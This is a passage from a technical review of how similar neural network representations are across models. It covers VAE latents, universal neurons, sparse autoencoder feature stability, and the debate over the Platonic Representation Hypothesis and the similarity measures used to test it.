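They compared the full latent spaces of five models at a time, for several types of VAE and six settings of each. The models in a group mostly carried the same information. This was trivial for the car pictures, because most models kept all the images apart. The results for smallnorb, a set of photographs of toys, are more informative, since no model kept more than about 80% of the information. On smallnorb, two types of VAE were fairly consistent across runs even when a stronger penalty made them keep much less information. The consistency of a third type, DIP-I, depended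 strongly on the setting, although the amount of information it kept did not.

In all three datasets for which the researchers tracked training, the models diverged at about the point where they began to take in much more information. They then converged again and ended with nearly the same information.

To compare single dimensions, Murphy and colleagues used 50 models per group. They computed normalized mutual information (NMI) between every pair of dimensions across the models, up to 500 dimensions in total, and looked for clusters that carried the same information. The contrast with the full spaces was clearest for photographs of faces, where the models' full spaces carried nearly the same information but divided it among their dimensions differently. One fragment of that information, the background colour, recurred very reliably, while most of the others recurred much less reliably.

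Training affects how consistently models divide information among their dimensions. In VAEs trained on pictures of simple shapes with a weak penalty on information, only a dimension for the shape's size recurred across models. With a penalty four times as strong, dimensions for horizontal and vertical position also recurred.

The car pictures produced the most consistent single dimensions, although agreement between full spaces was uninformative there. Seven fragments recurred across the 50 models. They did not correspond to the labelled properties of the images, and three mixed the camera angle with the car's identity, so a test that checked each dimension against the labels would have missed this agreement. Other types of VAE learned similar fragments with some differences, such as one type putting window tint and body colour in the same dimension while two others separated them.

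### How layers can match when their units do not

In the earlier example with a + b and b − a, a rotation left two layers in complete agreement although no single variables matched. In a wide layer, even the closest matches are very weak. Suppose a layer of network 1 has d independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and network 2 has the same layer after a random rotation. Each layer determines the other exactly, and linear CKA, CCA and Procrustes similarity are all 1.

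The correlation between a variable in network 1 and a variable in network 2 is an entry of the rotation matrix. In a layer of d variables, these entries are typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.018 when d is 3,072. The best match among all 3,072 variables in network 2 has a correlation of only about 0.07, which explains half a percent of the variance. But a weighted sum of all of network 2's variables recovers each variable in network 1 exactly.

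*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a measure for comparing single neurons. It pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs and ignores only their order. When two layers differ in size, a neuron can partly match several others.

Rotation also affects how easy neurons are to interpret. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it can make neurons respond to several unrelated features even when the features' directions remain perpendicular. However, it may not be possible to rotate a trained network's layers freely, because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions.

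*Complete or Sparse* proves, for one kind of model, that neurons line up with single latent variables if activations cannot be negative and training favours small ones. Without such constraints, the layer is guaranteed only to contain a linear mixture of the latents. With two non-negative variables, almost any rotation would break the first constraint by making some values negative, because the values fill the quarter of the plane between the positive axes.

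### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how closely neurons correspond across language models trained from five random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they then found the most highly correlated neuron in each of the others.

The highest of many correlations will be well above 0 by chance, so they needed a baseline. They randomly rotated each layer of the other model and found the best correlation again. If a network's own axes were no more meaningful than any others, the two correlations would be about the same. A neuron counted as universal if its best correlation exceeded the baseline by an average of more than 0.5 across the other models.

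In GPT2-medium, about 1.3% of neurons passed (1,253 of 98,304). The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but higher in GPT2-small, at 4.2%. Many universal neurons had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter of the alphabet, one to a comma just before the current token, and another to medical text. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, while the activity of other neurons looked much more like Gaussian noise.

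*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a later study of GPT2-small, shows how much the count of universal neurons depends on the cutoff. After 300,000 training steps, 11.3% of neurons passed a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. Most appeared early, since 4.7% already passed 0.5 after 100,000 steps. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next.

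Nandan and colleagues also found that setting universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to other neurons, especially in the first layer. This suggests that universal neurons are important for the model's predictions. But Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which may explain part of the effect.

These counts do not measure whether one model's neurons are functions of the other's. A neuron can pass with a correlation of 0.7, which leaves about half of its variance unexplained, but it fails if its information is spread over several neurons in the other model, even if those neurons together determine it exactly. Predicting each neuron from the other model's whole layer would distinguish these cases. The low percentages are therefore good evidence that few neurons have a close individual counterpart,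 but weak evidence about how much information the layers share.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong units to compare, the rarely active features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract from a layer might be better. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same features, apart from their order and sign, but current SAEs are far from meeting this definition.

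Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and each feature had one direction for reading the activations and another for writing them back. An algorithm paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if both of its directions were paired with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

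Only 42% of features were shared, and the share fell to 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features. Even among nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear explanations, so a single SAE misses some interpretable features.

Both SAEs in each pair take the same activations as input, so this is an extreme case of layers that match while their units do not. If comparing a network with itself yields 42% shared features, a similar figure for two separate networks would not be evidence that they differ.

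The share of matched features also depends on the size of the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The number of matched features still rose from 470 to 17,856, so larger SAEs had more repeatable features and many more unrepeatable ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison from pairs of SAEs to 96, all trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three types of SAE. ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on total activity, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active features, and JumpReLU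 SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 4% | 60% |

ReLU SAEs were the most repeatable but reconstructed the activations less well. More training helped, but about 8% of a TopK SAE's features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

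Unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features activate less often. Substrings appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often represented phrases and broader meanings.

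### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that single unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but the subspace they span did. The main directions of one run's unstable features captured most of the variation among another run's. However, the subspace has an effective dimension of around 60% of the layer's width, and a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the variation on average. The stronger evidence is that, over a range of subspace sizes, the subspace from another run captured almost as much variation as a run's own.

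Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can describe a plane with many different sets of directions, just as a layer can hold the same information after a rotation. The simulation shows that this mechanism is enough to produce unstable features, though they do not claim it explains all of them.

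*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a related source of instability. A few activations in language models are far larger than the rest and dominate the first principal component, which different SAEs reconstruct from different features. SAEs trained on different models may also reconstruct similar components from different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work by Lan and colleagues, who found that SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models.

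Stability is still a useful check on single features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the stable features disappeared, while automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. Measuring stability this way requires many training runs, so *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for a signal that takes less compute, based on how closely a feature's neighbours crowd it. Using only a few runs can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. In a small test with five SAEs, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) found that the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much standard error as the choice of documents.

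Some of the most repeatable features are ordinary neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. In Gemma 3 4B, most of the features that two transcoders shared matched single neurons of the model. Only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million features reappeared with another seed, which is close to 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer (one for each sign). Two transcoders of the same model can both recover its neurons, but perhaps one in twenty or fewer of the neurons in a separately trained model would have a close match. Repeatability across seeds is therefore weak evidence that a feature will exist in another network.

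## The dispute over convergence in large models

Single features often fail to reappear even when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder on the same network. Whole representations look more alike than single features do. In 2024 a group at MIT proposed that representations become more alike as models improve, even when one model has learned only from images and the other only from text. Several groups have since measured largely the same vision and language models and disagreed about what, if anything, converges.

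### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and larger models more closely represent the reality that produces them. The expected causes of convergence are that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks favour simple solutions.

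For an idealised world, the argument is a proof. Suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share either. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, ends up with representations f that satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a,b) is the probability that observations a and b occur close together. These probabilities are the same for two images as for their two captions. The image model and the text model therefore have the same table of dot products, up to a constant, and the same distances between inputs. Equal distances mean that one representation is a rotated and shifted copy of the other, so each determines the other.

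The measured agreement was much weaker than this. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and computed mKNN with k = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. This means the closest pair of models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

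"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used mKNN, which compares nearest neighbours, partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. It also argued that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. But in its idealised proof, all distances agree, including that one, so the measurements tested a much weaker claim than the proof supports.

### Chance similarity and the choice of layers

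Gröger and colleagues applied their permutation calibration to the same 1,024 pairs, using all 204 combinations of 12 language models and 17 vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. CKA with a very narrow kernel, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. More capable language models seemed to match the vision models better on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours were.

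Gröger and colleagues derived the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis from this result. It holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the result, arguing that anyone who accepts the Platonic hypothesis without a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation.

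Shi and colleagues think that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. CKA's chance baseline rises with effective dimension, so it differs between layers, while mKNN's does not. When researchers shuffle the inputs and take the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest baseline determine the threshold, and those may not be the layers that match.

Calibrating the maximum CKA across layers can reverse a trend, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one layer of a language model matches a vision model, with a CKA of 0.40 in a small language model and 0.50 in a large one, and a baseline of 0.05 in both. A second layer matches nothing, but its baseline is 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one. Calibrating the maximum subtracts roughly the second layer's baseline, so the calibrated score falls from 0.33 to 0.29. The calibrated score for the matching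 layer alone would rise from 0.37 to 0.47.

Shi and colleagues measured how the maximum CKA changes with size in four families of language models. Each trend in the table is a rank correlation between size and score, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
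| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA rose faster with model size than the threshold did. When the researchers instead calibrated CKA at a fixed depth, either the middle or the last layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families. Calibration barely changed the mKNN trends.

The case is not conclusive. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 each had only three sizes, and three points can show a trend by chance. Contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend on LLaMA-1, to −0.88, so the order of the two steps is not the whole explanation. Gröger and colleagues can also point out that several other global measures lost their trends, but those measures were computed with the same calibrated maximum.

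Even the treatment of extreme activations can decide the result. The original study clipped them before computing distances. Without clipping, the CKA trend at BLOOMZ's middle layer fell from 0.70 to −1.00, and the mKNN trend fell from 0.84 to −0.92. So the loss of the CKA trend is weak evidence against global convergence, and whether the mKNN trend persists depends on a preprocessing step that few readers would notice.

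### Larger evaluation sets

With 1,024 inputs, ten neighbours are about 1% of the set, so an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mKNN fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million pairs with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

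For example, given a photograph of a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small collection. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Most of the matches that remained in the large collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

Among a million pairs, better language models also no longer shared more neighbours with DINOv2 when k was 10. When k was 1% of the collection, or 10,000 neighbours, the overlap stayed about as high as in the small set, and better models again shared more. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories and little more. In their view, the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is also coarse, because it was also measured on the nearest 1% of neighbours.

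One objection is that chance overlap also shrinks as the collection grows. Among 15 million pairs it would be less than 0.000001, so the measured overlap of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree whatever the size of the collection. They also enlarged the collection for pairs of models with the same modality, and overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the fall is not an automatic result of using more inputs.

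Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to keeping k fixed as the set grows, which makes mKNN measure similarity at a finer scale. They enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384 and fitted a straight line to log mKNN against the log of the set's size.

| Pair of models | Typical slope | Effect of ten times as many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model, different seeds | −0.01 | Overlap falls by about 2% |
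| Two vision models | −0.21 | Falls by about 38% |
| Vision and language | −0.57 | Falls by about 73% |
| Unrelated representations | −1.00 | Falls by 90% |

These results agree with those of Koepke and colleagues, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about interpretation. A score of 0.135 among 1,024 inputs and a score of 0.008 among 15 million measure agreement at different scales, the first coarse and the second fine, so the second does not refute the first. But full convergence would require agreement at both scales, and vision and language models agree little at the fine scale.

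Short captions may be part of the reason, because they leave out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues had already suggested that the information shared by the inputs limits alignment, and found that more detailed captions increased it. When Koepke and colleagues had a language model describe ImageNet photographs in up to 500 words, alignment stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. CKA between vision and language models then reached 83–92% of its level between two vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%.

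The difference between CKA and RSA is consistent with the earlier point that a few high-variance directions can determine CKA. When the researchers kept only the top three directions, which accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, RSA between vision and language was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55.

Another of their results fits less well with the idea that the models share only categories. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language models was 77–85% of RSA between vision models, a larger share than for the whole set. Two vision models may also agree less within a class, which would raise this percentage. Even so, models that shared only categories would score about 0 within a class.

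### Newer language models

The hypothesis also predicts that alignment will keep rising. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs to see whether the straight line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' alignment. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average alignment. It remained partly predictive on two older measures of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Using larger versions of DINOv2 did not change the levelling-off in alignment.

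Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the problem was the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of 1,024 pairs. With careful human-written descriptions, mKNN correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and calibration did not change this. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 with short synthetic captions. Shortening the human-written descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference.

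This is good evidence that noisy captions hide part of the trend, but it does not settle whether alignment has levelled off. The 21 models include old and weak ones, so the correlation across all of them can be positive even if the newest have stopped improving. Alignment also had no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The experiment used 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so it measured alignment at the same coarse scale as the original experiment.

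Herbst and colleagues also report that, on the better captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an mKNN above 0.3. That is higher than the score for the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained together, but well below the score of about 0.5 that two models of the same modality reach.

### Spanning trees and distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found could come from either difference. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two with a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree links all the inputs with the shortest possible total length and no loops, so 1,024 inputs need 1,023 edges. The score is the share of edges that two models' trees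 have in common.

After calibration, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then asked for distances to agree as well. Each shared edge, or each shared neighbour in mKNN, now counted only

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. With τ = 0.1, for example, a 10% mismatch reduces the count from 1 to 0.39.

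| τ | Share of mKNN kept | Share of tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The rise with model size also flattened as τ fell, and videos paired with text gave the same pattern. You et al. conclude that models converge in local and global structure, but much less in geometry.

A typical mismatch of about 18% between the distances could produce percentages this low. If |ln(d₁/d₂)| follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, which corresponds to that mismatch, the formula gives 85%, 37% and 6%, close to the whole mKNN column. It is hard to say whether 18% is a lot, because distances between points in many dimensions tend to be similar anyway. The flattening is better evidence, although only about one shared edge in twenty still counts at τ = 0.01, which would make any trend noisier.

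Shi and colleagues question whether the tree is a global measure. It always contains the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that edge were missing, adding it would create a loop, and removing the input's other edge in the loop would shorten the tree. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared edges were nearest-neighbour edges. That would explain why tree overlap and mKNN ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

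The other edges join clusters of inputs, so they carry global information. Models shared more of these edges than chance would predict in 93% of pairs at the middle layer and in every pair at the last layer. This supports You and colleagues' claim that some global structure is shared. It is still unclear whether that shared structure grows with model size, as convergence requires.

### An order of criteria

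Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks which kinds of agreement imply which others. Shi and colleagues arrange the criteria by strength. Leaving out a few intermediate steps, and assuming that no two distances are equal, each item below implies the next:

1. The models agree on all distances.
2. They agree on all distances up to a common scale, which gives a linear CKA of 1.
3. They agree on the order of all distances, from shortest to longest.
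4. They agree on how each input ranks the others by distance.
5. They agree on each input's k nearest neighbours.

Agreement on the spanning tree follows from the third item but not from the fourth, because building the tree means comparing distances from different inputs. The tree also does not determine the k nearest neighbours, so two models can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

The original claim is at the top of this list, and its evidence is at the bottom. The calibrated CKA scores, the spanning trees and that evidence can all be correct at the same time. Changing the number of inputs, the layers or the preprocessing also changes the test, even when the measure keeps the same name.

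The ordering also suggests that models might agree on the order of distances and differ only in how they stretch them, which would help the Platonic side. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, where two contrastive learners with different loss functions come to agree on the order of all distances. Where one has squared distances D, the other has 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), with t a fixed constant. CKA between them stays below 1 however much data they get.

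Real models do not seem to work this way. For the vision and language pairs, a straight-line fit from one model's squared distances to the other's left a large discrepancy, and allowing any increasing curve explained only about another 0.1% or less of the total. When the researchers trained small image networks with the two losses, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs. Most of the discrepancy therefore comes from differences in which inputs are closer together, rather than from a stretching of the distances.

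### Maps between vision and language

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, offer the most direct support for shared global geometry. One of them, Phillip Isola, also helped propose the original hypothesis. Using separate sets of images and captions with no known pairs, they looked for a single rotation to align a vision model's representations with a language model's. Their method matches clusters in one space to clusters in the other, as mini-vec2vec does in much the same way, then alternates between guessing pairs and refitting the rotation.

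On the COCO photographs, the true caption ranked on average behind 15.4% of the candidates, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also used the same rotations to sort CIFAR-10 images into 10 classes by comparing them with the class names, with 47.4% accuracy. Random vectors could not do this. The method worked better for pairs of models with higher CKA, so this global measure predicted performance on tasks that were defined without it.

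Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that the match is coarse. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, ranks only 0.06% of candidates ahead of the correct one. But the method may understate what the models share. Shi and colleagues point to a test of the method in which a single speech model processed two speakers reading the same sentences. Comparing the vectors without transforming them would have matched every sentence correctly, but the method ranked 26.5% of candidates ahead of the correct one.

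By contrast, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute the misalignment to the data and so expect it to persist at any scale. They also find that combined vision-language models with better-aligned components made fewer errors of the kinds studied. Their alignment result is compatible with the earlier one if a linear map can capture the broad arrangement of images and captions but not the detail.

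Another reply is that the usual language models are the wrong ones to test. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. It proves that two such networks, trained on different modalities, learn the same representation up to a rotation if both modalities depict the same world and the paired views relate the same states of it. A text encoder built on this idea, with 109 million parameters, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size. This supports convergence but is evidence against the claim that scale drives it.

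### What the dispute implies about determination

In most of the comparisons described so far, both networks received the same input, so each layer could trivially determine the other. A photograph and its caption are different inputs, and neither determines the other. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt. If the images are equally likely and the vision model tells them apart, the text leaves log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, of uncertainty about the vision model's representation. In another part of the dataset, each image has 11 different captions, so by the same reasoning the image leaves about 3.5 bits of uncertainty about the text model's representation. The two representations therefore cannot fully determine each other on this dataset, however good the models are. Both models could still determine some summary of the scene, such as its category.

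The 1,024 Wikipedia pairs don't show this because each image has only one caption, so a lookup table again links the two sets of representations perfectly.

Shared neighbours suggest that the relation between two representations is locally continuous, which makes it more useful than a lookup table: small changes in one usually go with small changes in the other. Suppose that X places inputs evenly over a plane and Y doubles one of the two coordinates. Each determines the other, but for large k they share only about 78% of their k nearest neighbours. On X's plane, an input's nearest neighbours under X fill a circle, while those under Y fill an ellipse of equal area that is twice as long as it is wide, and the two shapes overlap by about 78%. Adding more inputs does not change this share as long as k remains a small fraction of them.

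Shi and colleagues conjecture that this holds in general, so that mKNN at a fixed k levels off above 0 when a smooth one-to-one map links the representations. It falls to 0 if one model separates inputs that are arbitrarily close in the other. mKNN barely fell for two language models that differed only in their seed. It fell steeply for vision and language models, as expected if each also encodes fine detail that the other lacks. However, a very rough function could produce the same fall, so this is evidence against a smooth relation but not against one representation determining the other.

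Two models can disagree about distances even when their internal variables are functions of each other, because stretching one coordinate can lower CKA without removing any information. The distance mismatches that You and colleagues found and the low calibrated CKA scores therefore do not rule out such a relationship for whatever the two models share.

mKNN, CKA and tree overlap don't directly test whether one model's variables determine the other's, and they can't show the direction of determination. Direction matters because Acevedo and colleagues found that captions predicted photographs much better than photographs predicted captions. A direct test would fit a map from the text model to the vision model, then measure how much of the vision model's variation within a single category the map predicts from new captions. For a fair comparison, the text model would need to read several independent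 descriptions of each image, since one caption may omit the relevant detail.
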